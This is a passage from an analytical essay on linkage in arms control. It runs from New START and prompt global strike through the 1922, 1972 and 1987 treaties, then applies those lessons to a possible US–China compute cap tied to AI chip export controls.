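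As with missile defense, Russia's argument depends mostly on what the United States might build later. It is somewhat stronger for conventional strike, because the missiles that could destroy silos already exist in large numbers and have many other uses.

### Prompt Global Strike and New START

Russia's best-known complaint was about Prompt Global Strike, an American effort to develop conventional weapons that could hit targets anywhere in the world within about an hour. Early proposals put conventional warheads on long-range missiles built to carry nuclear ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2021), officials later emphasized hypersonic weapons more, which travel at over five times the speed of sound and maneuver in flight.

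The Pentagon had not settled on a purpose for the program. In the interview *Silver Bullet*, Acton (2014) repeated one expert's description of the program as "a missile looking for a mission." Acton listed four possible missions, including attacks on a new nuclear state's arsenal and on Chinese antisatellite weapons, but none was an attack on Russia's deterrent.

Prompt weapons may be worse than cruise missiles at destroying silos. Acton pointed out that they would have to slow down to release a warhead that could penetrate the ground, and would then be easier to shoot down. Their speed matters more against command posts. The Russian analyst Alexei Arbatov said at the 2013 discussion that Russia would see boost-glide weapons, which are launched by rocket and then glide through the upper atmosphere, as ideal for killing its leaders. They fly too low for early-warning radars to detect, and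 nobody can predict where they will turn.

American officials mainly discussed the danger that Russia might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one, while Russian officials mainly feared that the missile would hit its target. Launch notifications and warhead inspections could reduce the first danger but would not address the second.

During the New START negotiations, Russia sought a ban on conventional warheads on long-range ballistic missiles. The United States refused but agreed to count them under the treaty's 1,550-warhead ceiling, according to the Congressional Research Service. Each conventional warhead would therefore take the place of a nuclear one. This was a minor constraint for the United States because it planned to deploy very few. The rule still gave Russia some protection against a large conventional missile force until the treaty expired in February 2026.

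The treaty did not limit bombers converted to conventional use, or cruise missiles on attack submarines and surface ships. It probably would not have limited boost-glide weapons either. Russia could raise a new weapon in the treaty's consultative commission, but the United States did not have to agree to count it.

START I had been stricter than New START. Miasnikov, in *Strategic Conventional Arms*, describes four American submarines that the Navy had converted to carry up to 154 Tomahawks each, or 616 in all. START I still counted each submarine as 24 ballistic missile launchers. New START let the United States remove them from the count after showing Russian inspectors that the tubes could no longer launch ballistic missiles. Miasnikov also found that New START's definitions might have allowed the United States to deploy any number of fixed launchers outside silos for conventional ballistic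 missiles. START I had banned such launchers.

### What a treaty could have limited

Miasnikov suggested several measures short of a ban:

- agreement on which conventional weapons count as strategic;
- exchanges of information about long-range cruise missiles at sea;
- limits on where submarines carrying them may patrol;
- limits on future long-range conventional weapons, with ways to check them.

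Acton supported counting all prompt strike weapons in a future treaty. He also proposed that American and Russian experts jointly study whether conventional weapons could destroy silos. Miasnikov welcomed the idea but expected the experts to find it extremely difficult to agree, because the answer depends so much on the type of warhead and on where submarines can hide.

Deciding which weapons count as strategic is hard because a Tomahawk that could attack a silo can also attack an airfield in a regional war. A low limit on such missiles would therefore restrict the United States in conflicts that have nothing to do with Russia. Verifying the limit would also be hard because inspectors would have to count missiles aboard attack submarines and surface ships, which New START did not cover. If a state demanded limits on military AI in return for a lower compute cap, the other side might likewise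 object that those limits would restrict it in unrelated conflicts.

Russia also had little to offer in return on precision weapons, because the United States was far ahead in them. Miasnikov proposed looking for a broader trade, in which Russia might make concessions on tactical nuclear weapons in return for progress on missile defense and conventional strike. This would be a substantive linkage, because limits on NATO's precision weapons should reduce Russia's need for tactical nuclear ones. But the governments never got far enough to find out what concessions Russia would make in return for what limits.

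### How the list grew

On May 23, 2013, about a month before Obama called in Berlin for further nuclear cuts, General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, rejected a deal limited to nuclear arms. The Moscow Times' *Russia Skeptical of Any Deeper Nuclear Cuts* (2013) reports that he wanted parallel reductions in precision weapons. He said other countries had an "indisputable quantitative and qualitative advantage" in them and could use them against strategic facilities.

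Russian officials also gave other reasons for resisting further cuts. Putin said in February 2012 that other nuclear states would have to join the next reductions. In March 2013, Sergei Ivanov, then Putin's chief of staff, said that Russia was not interested in further cuts because it was modernizing its nuclear forces and did not want to destroy weapons that had just entered service. American concessions on missile defense or precision weapons would not have addressed Ivanov's objection.

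By February 2016, Russia's list of conditions had grown. The Obama administration marked the treaty's fifth anniversary by renewing its call for talks, and Ryabkov said in several interviews that they were not possible. In translations by MEMRI, an American media-monitoring organization, he cites missile defense, Prompt Global Strike, the arsenals of other nuclear states and the possibility of weapons in space. He also complained that American sanctions were undermining Russia's defense industry.

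Russia's 2010 military doctrine already listed the militarization of space among the main dangers, and in 2016 Ryabkov said that it was very difficult to discuss further nuclear cuts without any restrictions on space weapons. Russia's complaint about sanctions was different, because an arms treaty could limit space weapons but would not normally settle a dispute over sanctions.

The break with arms control came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In June 2023 the Biden administration offered talks without preconditions on what should follow New START. Russia refused that December in a diplomatic note citing NATO, the conflict over Ukraine and the general state of relations (quoted at length in Flatoff and Kimball, 2024, *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*). In January 2024 Lavrov added that an American "hybrid war" against Russia left no basis even for discussing strategic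 stability.

Pranay Vaddi, a White House arms control official, replied that Russia had linked arms control to other political issues in a way not seen since the Cold War, and had not made a counterproposal. Ryabkov had already complained about sanctions in 2016, so the linkage was less new than Vaddi suggested, but by December 2023 politics had become the main reason for Russia's refusal.

It remained important after Trump returned to office. In June 2026, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Ryabkov said that Washington was signaling some interest in talks, but that a full dialogue would require a change in American policy toward Russia. In September he complained that the United States was pushing Russia out of important markets, including energy, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva. The next month, Vedomosti reported, he told journalists that he still saw no basis for resuming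 the dialogue.

### Sincere conditions or a pretext?

If Russia sincerely feared precision weapons, the fear should appear in its military planning as well as its diplomacy, and should have begun before it was useful in negotiations. Its objections to lower ceilings should be stronger than its objections to existing ones. Russia should also be able to say which weapons it wants to limit, and show interest when the other side offers to limit them.

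A government looking for a pretext, by contrast, would stay vague about what might satisfy it, add new objections over time, and show little interest in partial solutions.

Snyder cites Russian military analysts who raised the threat to silos as early as 1999, after NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. Near the end of the Clinton administration, American officials learned of Russian calculations that nuclear and precision conventional weapons together could destroy 90% of Russia's strategic arsenal. That would leave a tenth, the same share as in the illustrative formula before any further conventional threat is added.

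Russia's concern about precision conventional strike has also lasted. CNA (2025), an American research organization, found that Russian military thinkers were still chiefly preoccupied with Prompt Global Strike and missile defense. Their writings still describe a massed air and missile attack on Russia's nuclear forces and command system at the start of a war. Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025) argue in *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine* that these fears became more acute after 2017 and influenced Russia's declared nuclear policy and weapons purchases. It would be odd for Russia to maintain such a large literature for more than twenty years just to have an excuse at arms control talks, although armed forces everywhere have reason to exaggerate threats when they want money.

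Russia's treatment of the existing ceilings is also consistent with a sincere concern. In December 2019 Putin offered to extend New START immediately and without preconditions, although American precision weapons remained unlimited. The formula gives Russia a reason to accept 1,550 warheads under these conditions and refuse 1,000. But a government that simply wanted to keep its new missiles would have made the same choice, so the offer does little to distinguish the two explanations.

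The first evidence of a pretext is Russia's vagueness. In 2012 Miasnikov wrote that Moscow had clearly named only conventional ballistic missiles and Prompt Global Strike, and preferred to keep its position on bombers and cruise missiles ambiguous. Moscow later singled out American sea-launched cruise missiles, but there is little sign that it proposed a number or a method of inspection. The article in Russia in Global Affairs noted that Russian officials wanted to count whatever might weaken a retaliatory strike, yet did not mention air defenses, which could shoot down bombers and which Russia has in large numbers.

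Russia may also have turned down a partial solution. Miasnikov cites Arbatov's account that the United States offered to limit long-range sea-launched cruise missiles during the New START negotiations and Russia refused to discuss it. The refusal would be strong evidence of a pretext if the offer covered conventional Tomahawks. But the United States had just decided to retire its nuclear Tomahawks, and the offer may have covered only nuclear missiles. In that case, Russia would have given up weapons it wanted in exchange for ones the United States was already abandoning.

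Russia has meanwhile built precision weapons of its own. In *Russia and strategic non-nuclear deterrence*, Akimenko (2021) describes a shift in Russian thinking toward deterring enemies with such weapons. This makes Moscow less likely to accept equal limits, but it is little evidence of whether Moscow's stated fear of these weapons is sincere, since a government can want a weapon it also fears.

Russia had a better reason not to make counterproposals in the 2010s than in 2023. In the 2010s, the United States firmly rejected limits on missile defense and was unwilling to bring conventional cruise missiles into nuclear talks, so Russian diplomats could reasonably have thought a detailed proposal pointless. In 2023, the United States offered to talk without preconditions. Russia could have responded with the demands it had been making for a decade, but instead it said that relations were too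 bad for talks.

The two explanations are compatible. Russia's generals could sincerely fear for their silos while Ivanov wanted to protect new missiles and the foreign ministry wanted leverage over sanctions. The conditions on missile defense and precision strike look substantive, while those on sanctions and energy markets look tactical. The war in Ukraine is harder to classify, because it may have convinced Moscow not to trust any agreement with Washington.

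If the motives were mixed, a concession on precision weapons might have been necessary but not sufficient for deeper cuts. The best time to find out was probably between 2011 and 2013, before the annexation of Crimea added more disputes. Washington could have offered a specific limit on sea-launched cruise missiles in return for a ceiling of 1,000 warheads. A Russian counteroffer would have suggested that the fear was driving the refusal, and a flat rejection would have pointed to Ivanov's explanation. The limit would have somewhat restricted the United States in its other wars, and the Obama administration did not offer it.

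## Earlier agreements that settled or separated linked issues

Nobody knows whether trading cruise missiles for warheads would have worked, but governments have made comparable bargains. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than America's in return for limits on American bases. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses and offensive missiles in two agreements signed on the same day. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate a class of missiles, after Moscow stopped insisting on limits on missile defense as a condition.

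### Battleships and Pacific bases, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. At a conference that opened in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed scrapping many of them and halting construction. Japan would keep three tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for every five kept by each of the other two, or 60%. Japan's naval planners wanted 70% of the American tonnage, which they considered the minimum for defending their home waters.

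Hughes got his ratio. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives these ceilings:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty also stopped almost all new battleship construction for ten years and named the ships each navy had to give up. The American list had 28 ships, 13 of them unfinished.

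In return, Japan got Article XIX, which froze fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The United States could not build new bases or enlarge its repair yards in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians, although Hawaii was exempt. Britain accepted the same restriction for Hong Kong and for its islands east of 110° east longitude, which left it free to build at Singapore. Japan accepted it for Formosa (now Taiwan), the Kuriles and several other island groups, but not for its home islands.

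Bases affected the ratio because a fleet weakens as it steams away from its docks and fuel. If a fleet lost a tenth of its initial strength for every thousand nautical miles, an American fleet of 525,000 tons sailing about 3,400 miles from Hawaii to Tokyo Bay would arrive with the strength of roughly 347,000 tons. Japan's 315,000 tons would be 91% of that. If Japan had won the 70% ratio it sought but the United States had built a fleet base on Guam, about 1,350 miles from Tokyo Bay, the American fleet would have arrived with the strength of 454,000 tons, and Japan's 367,500 tons would have been only 81% of that. On these figures, the freeze on bases was worth more to Japan than the ships it gave up.

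Unlike state A in the invented bargain, Hughes could see the other side's instructions, because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation. One telegram told the delegates to fall back to 60% only if they had to, and in that case to seek a freeze on Pacific defenses. Knowing this helped Hughes hold firm on the ratio. The telegram is also good evidence that Japan's demand for a freeze was substantive, since Tokyo linked the two issues in private as well.

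Japan had other reasons to settle. Its chief delegate, the naval minister Katō Tomosaburō, recognized that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan also won a smaller point by insisting on keeping the *Mutsu*, a newly completed battleship that Hughes's first plan would have scrapped. The treaty therefore let the United States finish two more battleships and Britain build two new ones. The capital-ship ceilings for the three navies rose by 5% from Hughes's original figures.

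Article XIX required little sacrifice from the United States at first, because Congress had shown little desire to pay for a fleet base on Guam. Even in 1939, after the restriction had lapsed, the House of Representatives refused to fund improvements to Guam's harbor. The strategic disadvantage was greater, because the freeze made Japan the dominant power in the region and left Hong Kong exposed, according to an article on the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

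Two companion treaties dealt with the political disputes behind the naval race. The Four-Power Treaty committed the United States, Britain, France and Japan to respect one another's Pacific islands. It also ended an alliance between Britain and Japan that Washington disliked. The Nine-Power Treaty committed its signatories to respect China's independence and territory.

No clause in the 1922 Washington naval treaty made its limits depend on the promises about China. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, Secretary of State Henry Stimson argued in a public letter that the United States had given up its lead in battleships, and its right to fortify Guam and the Philippines, partly because of those promises. He had no legal way to act on this argument, because the treaty allowed no exit before the end of 1936 except in wartime.

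### The cruisers the treaty left uncapped

The conference failed to limit the total tonnage of smaller warships because of another linkage. France wanted 90,000 tons of submarines. Britain, which German submarines had brought close to starvation during the war, refused to limit anti-submarine ships unless other navies limited their submarines. France also declared, when it ratified the treaty, that the ratios could not extend to other kinds of ship.

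The treaty therefore limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not the number a navy could build. Navies soon treated the maximum as a standard design. A 1927 conference in Geneva broke down over how to limit cruisers. By 1930 Britain had built or begun 15 new cruisers with 8-inch guns, and Japan 12.

The treaty also encouraged navies to build aircraft carriers. As the U.S. Navy's historians point out, the navies had nearly filled their battleship allowances but had used little of their carrier allowances, and the treaty let each of them convert two existing capital-ship hulls into carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

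Governments finally capped cruisers in London in 1930. Their treaty, which NavWeaps reproduces as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also extended the pause in battleship construction through 1936. The treaty allowed the United States 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Japan got parity in submarines and about 70% of the American tonnage in smaller surface ships. It did not get new limits on American bases to go with its lower ratio in large cruisers. The Japanese naval staff objected bitterly, and an ultranationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who had backed the treaty.

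In 1934 Japan demanded the same overall ceiling as the United States and Britain, which refused. On December 29 it gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, two days before the deadline for ending it at the earliest permitted date, December 31, 1936. One country's notice ended the treaty for everyone, so the limits on ships and bases expired together on that date, after a little over 13 years. Japan's turn to conquest would probably have destroyed the treaty anyway. But the ratio caused much more trouble in 1930, when Japan had to accept it for another class of ship without a comparable concession on bases, which suggests that the earlier concession had made the ratio easier to accept.

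### Two agreements signed together, 1972

When strategic arms talks began in November 1969, Moscow and Washington held roughly the opposite of the positions they would take after New START. Moscow wanted to limit missile defenses and leave offensive missiles for later, while Washington insisted on limiting both. The Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly. The United States had stopped adding launchers, although it was preparing to put several warheads on each missile. An agreement on defenses alone, which Moscow formally proposed in December 1970, would have let the Soviet buildup continue. Garrity and Mahan trace the bargaining through President Nixon's secret recordings in *Nixon and Arms Control*.

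Nixon's leverage, a planned missile defense called Safeguard with up to 12 sites, was weaker than it looked. Burr (2001) recounts in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* that the program survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because Vice President Agnew broke a tied vote. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for proposing sites to protect American missiles.

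In April 1970 the Nixon administration offered to let each side defend only its capital. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them get money for more sites. But the Soviet delegation showed interest, and American officials began to worry that Congress would find out and see even less reason to pay for a larger system. The administration therefore had good reason to trade Safeguard before it lost its bargaining value.

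Kissinger made the offer on January 9, 1971, in a private meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The secretary of state and the chief American negotiator did not know about it. The United States would accept an agreement on missile defenses if the Soviet Union started no more land-based missile launchers and kept negotiating on offensive weapons. On May 20, Nixon (1971) read a joint statement on television announcing that the two governments would concentrate that year on an agreement to limit missile defenses and, "together with" concluding it, would agree on certain measures to limit offensive weapons.

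They immediately disagreed about what this meant. Kissinger had tried to get the word "simultaneously" into the private Soviet letter that accompanied the statement, but Dobrynin told him the letter already implied it and going back to the Politburo would cause delay. Soviet negotiators soon argued that the two sides should finish the agreement on defenses before discussing the missile freeze, even if they signed both together. This would have let Moscow secure the defense terms it wanted before deciding how much to concede on missiles. Kissinger responded by telling the American ambassador in West Germany to drag out separate talks on the status of Berlin. Berlin had no bearing on the military value of either limit, so he was using a tactical linkage to defend the substantive linkage between defenses and missiles.

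Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on May 26, 1972. The ABM Treaty had no end date and allowed each country two missile defense sites, which they cut to one in 1974. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles and limited the United States to 710 missile launchers on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union to 950 on 62. These limits would expire after five years unless the two sides replaced them sooner.

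The two agreements were most closely linked when they took effect. Article VIII of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), in the Federation of American Scientists' text, brought the freeze into force at the same time as the ABM Treaty, so neither government could ratify only the one it preferred. But the agreement had no provision for what would happen to the ABM Treaty when the freeze expired. Moscow would then still have permanent limits on American defenses, with no limit on its own missiles.

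The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, tried to close this gap with a unilateral statement on May 9, 1972, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972). The ABM Treaty let a party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardized its "supreme interests." Smith said that if the two sides did not agree on more complete offensive limits within five years, American supreme interests could be jeopardized, and that this "would constitute a basis for withdrawal from the ABM Treaty." Russia made the reverse link in 2010, when it warned that growth in American missile defenses could justify leaving a treaty on offensive weapons.

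Smith's deadline passed without a new treaty. The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, although both governments said they would go on observing it. They signed its successor, SALT II, in 1979, but it never entered into force. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty until 2002, when it left for other reasons. By 1977 it had little to gain by leaving, because Congress had already shut down the only missile defense site the country had built. Smith's threat would have been more frightening if the United States had been eager to build a large defense.

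The bargain still achieved a good deal. The ABM Treaty lasted for 30 years, and Kissinger told Congress that limiting defenses would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive missiles. The bargain did less to limit offensive weapons, because the freeze covered launchers but not bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. According to Semenov, deployed warheads doubled in the United States and tripled in the Soviet Union during the 1970s as both countries put several on each missile.

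Kissinger's office predicted in its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) that domestic critics would say the treaty left the country with a worthless defense of its missiles and did nothing about the offensive threat. Congress approved the freeze but, at the urging of Senator Henry Jackson, asked that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. The concession was tolerable for five years, but it made the next agreement harder to negotiate.

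### Reykjavik and the separation of intermediate-range missiles

By the mid-1980s Moscow was the side insisting on linkage. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks in Geneva in late 1983, when the United States began deploying Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe to counter the Soviet SS-20. To restart negotiations, the two foreign ministers agreed in January 1985 to consider and resolve the issues of strategic missiles, intermediate-range missiles and space weapons in relation to one another. The Soviet Union wanted this mainly because of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's program to develop missile defenses, including weapons in orbit.

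The framework left room for separate agreements. At their first summit that November, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to seek one on intermediate-range missiles. But in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, Gorbachev presented his proposals as a single package. He offered to halve strategic weapons and to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe, leaving each side 100 warheads elsewhere. He also dropped the Soviet demand to count British and French weapons. In exchange, the United States would have to observe the ABM Treaty for ten years and keep its work on space defenses inside laboratories. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

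Each leader thought the other had wrecked a historic agreement. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan complained that the package had "as its focus killing" SDI. In preparatory discussions published by the Hoover Institution, Gorbachev had warned that if the Soviet Union were drawn into another arms race, it would lose because it was already at the limit of its possibilities.

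On February 28, 1987, Gorbachev proposed taking intermediate-range missiles in Europe out of the package and concluding a separate agreement on them without delay. But he still said that deep cuts in strategic weapons should depend on keeping weapons out of space, because of the "organic interrelationship between these issues." The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1987) contains the full statement.

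### Why Gorbachev gave up the link

Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, emphasize that Gorbachev's circle had come to fear SDI less. The Soviet scientists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev doubted it could work, and Gorbachev had told the Politburo to "stop being afraid of SDI" as early as March 1986. At a forum in Moscow, Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had just released from exile, called for separate negotiations. Some accounts give his speech much of the credit.

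The records from that week point more directly to the American political calendar. On February 25, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a memorandum prompted by a visit by prominent Americans. Yakovlev argued that Gorbachev needed to sign a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles as soon as possible if he wanted a major strategic treaty while Reagan was still president. The Politburo approved the change the next day. Documents in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) show that American visitors had been giving Soviet officials similar advice, arguing that the package made further progress impossible.

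Reagan had another explanation, and in a statement on March 3 he congratulated the allies for their firmness (Reagan Library 1987). This is partly right, because the American missiles in Europe gave Gorbachev a strong reason to want a treaty. Gorbachev described the Pershing IIs as "a gun pressed to our temple." If the allies had sent the missiles home, he would have had much less reason to give up his own. But the allies had been firm since 1983, so their firmness does not explain why he changed his position specifically in February 1987.

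The fading fear of SDI is also only part of the answer. On the day of the announcement, the Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov still asked the American adviser Paul Nitze whether Reagan meant to violate the ABM Treaty, and complained that Washington would not discuss space weapons. If Moscow had stopped worrying about SDI altogether, it could have removed strategic missiles from the package too.

Gorbachev's choice fits the difference between substantive and tactical linkage rather well. He had been using a deal on European missiles to press the United States on SDI, which had failed at Reykjavik. He gave up that link but kept the one between space defenses and long-range missiles, which had a real military basis. SDI was supposed to protect the United States, and the SS-20 could not reach the American mainland from its bases. Eliminating the SS-20 would not make the rest of the Soviet arsenal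 more vulnerable to American interceptors, while removing the Pershing IIs would make Moscow safer whether or not SDI worked.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, worldwide. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The separation also broke a bargain inside the Soviet government. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had agreed at Reykjavik to give up intermediate-range missiles only as part of a package that limited SDI. In April 1987, Gorbachev agreed to include the Oka, a new missile that the military had tested to only 400 kilometers. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, he kept Akhromeyev out of the part of the meeting that dealt with the missile. The defense minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision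 a "state crime." Gorbachev was able to replace Sokolov in May, after a West German teenager flew a small plane through Soviet air defenses and landed near Red Square. But the military had to destroy 239 Okas, and many officers never forgave Gorbachev.

The INF Treaty stayed in force for 31 years. The United States withdrew in August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a cruise missile that violated it.

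### START I and a link kept in reserve

The Soviet Union linked strategic cuts to SDI until September 1989, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze said that Moscow would sign a strategic treaty without a new agreement on defenses. Negotiators had already settled the main numbers. The joint summit statement of December 1987, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, gave ceilings of 1,600 delivery systems and 6,000 warheads, and START I, signed in July 1991, kept them.

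Moscow kept some protection by declaring, six weeks before the signing, that START I could be viable only while both sides complied with the ABM Treaty. It added that an American withdrawal from that treaty could justify a Soviet withdrawal from START I. Russia did not withdraw when the United States left the ABM Treaty, and START I ran its full term.

Gorbachev's decision was less risky than it may appear. The ABM Treaty still prohibited a national missile defense, so he gave up a demand for new limits but kept the old ones. The warhead limit he was accepting was also high, which made a complete defense harder to build. With the illustrative values used earlier, a complete defense against 6,000 warheads would need 2,400 interceptors, six times as many as against 1,000.

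### Compensation, twin agreements and delinking

Compensation in another domain worked in 1922 because the concession on bases directly reduced the danger of having fewer ships. The United States also gave up little by making it, at least in the short run. A trade like this is harder to repeat in later rounds, because the state accepting the limit may want something new each time and the other may already have made its easiest concessions.

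Paired agreements let negotiators write each limit in the form that suits it, and a shared entry-into-force clause prevents either side from accepting one agreement and refusing the other. A compute cap and a chip-supply agreement could share such a clause. The 1972 agreements were linked less firmly in how they ended. Linking expiry as well gives the parties more reason to preserve the weaker agreement but puts the stronger one at risk. If the ABM Treaty had expired along with the freeze, Moscow would have had more reason to conclude SALT II on time, but when SALT II failed, both countries would also have lost the ABM Treaty, the more successful of the two 1972 agreements.

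Delinking produced the fastest result, but Gorbachev could delink at little risk. The intermediate-range missiles had little to do with SDI, and by the time he separated strategic missiles from SDI, he could rely on the ABM Treaty to limit missile defenses. Russia no longer had that protection when Obama proposed a much lower ceiling in 2013.

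## Chip export controls and US–China talks on AI

No treaty limits American export controls on AI chips the way the ABM Treaty limited missile defenses. The United States can tighten the controls at any time, and did so on November 16, 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

If governments tie a compute cap to another issue, it will most likely be chip export controls, because these already limit how much compute one of the parties can get. The link would also be harder to deny than the one between interceptors and warheads. American officials called their interceptors harmless to Russia, but they can't call the chip controls harmless to China, because the controls' declared purpose is to hold back China's most advanced AI.

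### What the controls restrict

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since then. The controls apply to companies headquartered in China even when those companies take delivery elsewhere, and to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

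Until November 2026, a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a third country. Giant data centers in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, closes most of this route. An exporter now needs a license to ship advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will supply a large volume of compute to a Chinese company. Centers that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company. It exempts recommendation systems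 run by online shops and social media companies.

The rule sets the threshold for a large volume at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance," which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow at most 10²⁴ operations in one training run. At full rated speed, 760 H100s could perform that many in just over two weeks, but real training runs often reach less than half the rated speed, so a month or more is realistic. The American rule is therefore looser on Chinese companies than the draft treaty would be on everyone. Data centers that share work over a network count together, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a run across several sites.

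The Bureau of Industry and Security writes in the Federal Register that the rule will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. A compute cap would restrict advanced training in both countries. Export controls and a cap are therefore linked in substance, and a Chinese negotiator can show this largely by citing the American government's own statement.

### An equal ceiling and a proportional cut

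Suppose that the United States holds 10 units of compute and China holds 2. That five-to-one ratio is a little low. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the economic research firm Rhodium Group, puts the gap in 2027 at six or seven to one unless the United States enforces its export controls more tightly.

| Agreement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 |
| Equal ceiling of 8, controls kept | 8 | 2, plus whatever it can make or buy elsewhere |
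| Equal ceiling of 8, controls lifted | 8 | up to 8 |
| Equal ceiling of 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each side halves its stock | 5 | 1 |

An equal ceiling of 8 units binds only the United States, which has to scrap 2. China may quadruple its stock, but whether it can depends largely on the export controls. China would therefore want the controls lifted so that it could reach 8 units, while the United States would want to keep them because otherwise it would be scrapping chips to let China catch up.

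If China demanded chips in return for accepting a ceiling of 8 units, the demand would look more like extortion than a fair exchange under the test Leebron takes from Oye. The ceiling takes nothing from China for now and 2 units from the United States, so China should want it even with the export controls in place. The demand becomes a fair exchange only if China expects to pass 8 units on its own before long.

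At an equal ceiling of 2, China already holds the maximum, so the controls no longer affect its permitted level. The United States has to scrap 8 units, four-fifths of its stock, and this loss would probably dominate the talks. At a ceiling of 1, both sides would have to scrap chips, and the controls would again not affect what either could legally own.

Halving stocks of 10 American units and 2 Chinese units leaves 5 and 1, which preserves the American lead. China can reach its limit by destroying one unit, without importing anything. But export controls helped keep its starting stock at 2. If China had been able to buy enough chips to reach 4 units, halving would have left it with 2. Beijing would therefore have a strong reason to demand looser controls before anyone counted the chips, or to delay the count until it had built more.

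This suggests that the link between chip controls and a cap would weaken under deep equal ceilings but persist under proportional cuts. Export controls only slow the arrival of new chips, and a state at its ceiling can't legally add any. Missile defense, by contrast, matters more after any deep cut, equal or proportional, because interceptors destroy existing warheads.

### Where the inference fails

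The inference holds only while the agreement is in force. Suppose the agreement collapses when both states are at the same ceiling. Over the next year, the United States can add 4 units, while China can add 1 if the controls have kept its chip industry weak and 3 if they have not.

| Equal ceiling | A year after collapse, China adds 1 | A year after collapse, China adds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 to 9 (ratio 1.3) | 12 to 11 (ratio 1.1) |
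| 2 | 6 to 3 (ratio 2.0) | 6 to 5 (ratio 1.2) |
| 0.5 | 4.5 to 1.5 (ratio 3.0) | 4.5 to 3.5 (ratio 1.3) |

The lower the ceiling, the more the ratio after a breakout depends on how fast each side can rebuild. Export controls work the same way as missile defense in this respect. A government that trusted the agreement to last would worry less about export controls under a ceiling of 2 units than under one of 8, while a government that expected it to collapse would worry more.

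Buying American chips would not solve this problem for China, because the United States would stop selling them the day the agreement collapsed. The right-hand column applies to China only if it can make advanced chips itself. So as the compute cap is lowered, China's demand should shift from chips to the machines that make them.

The level at which the controls stop mattering also depends on how tight they are, and tighter controls make that level harder to reach. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 the American lead could be as small as 3 to 1 or as large as 17 to 1, depending on American policy and China's success in making chips. A ceiling at a third of the American stock would be low enough if the lead were 3 to 1, but it would have to fall to about 6% if the lead were 17 to 1.

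A compromise between equal and proportional ceilings would also make export controls an issue again. Ceilings of 5 and 3 units, the ratio Japan accepted for its navy in 1922, would let China's compute grow by half, from 2 units to 3, and China would want to know where it would get the chips for the extra unit.

A cap on training runs but not on chip stocks raises a different problem, because China would still want chips for its economy and armed forces almost regardless of how low the cap was. China could use all of a 10²⁴ FLOP allowance with the chips it has, as DeepSeek-V3 showed, so export controls would not affect its permitted training. But the United States would still have several times as many chips for running existing models.

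### From Geneva to the H200

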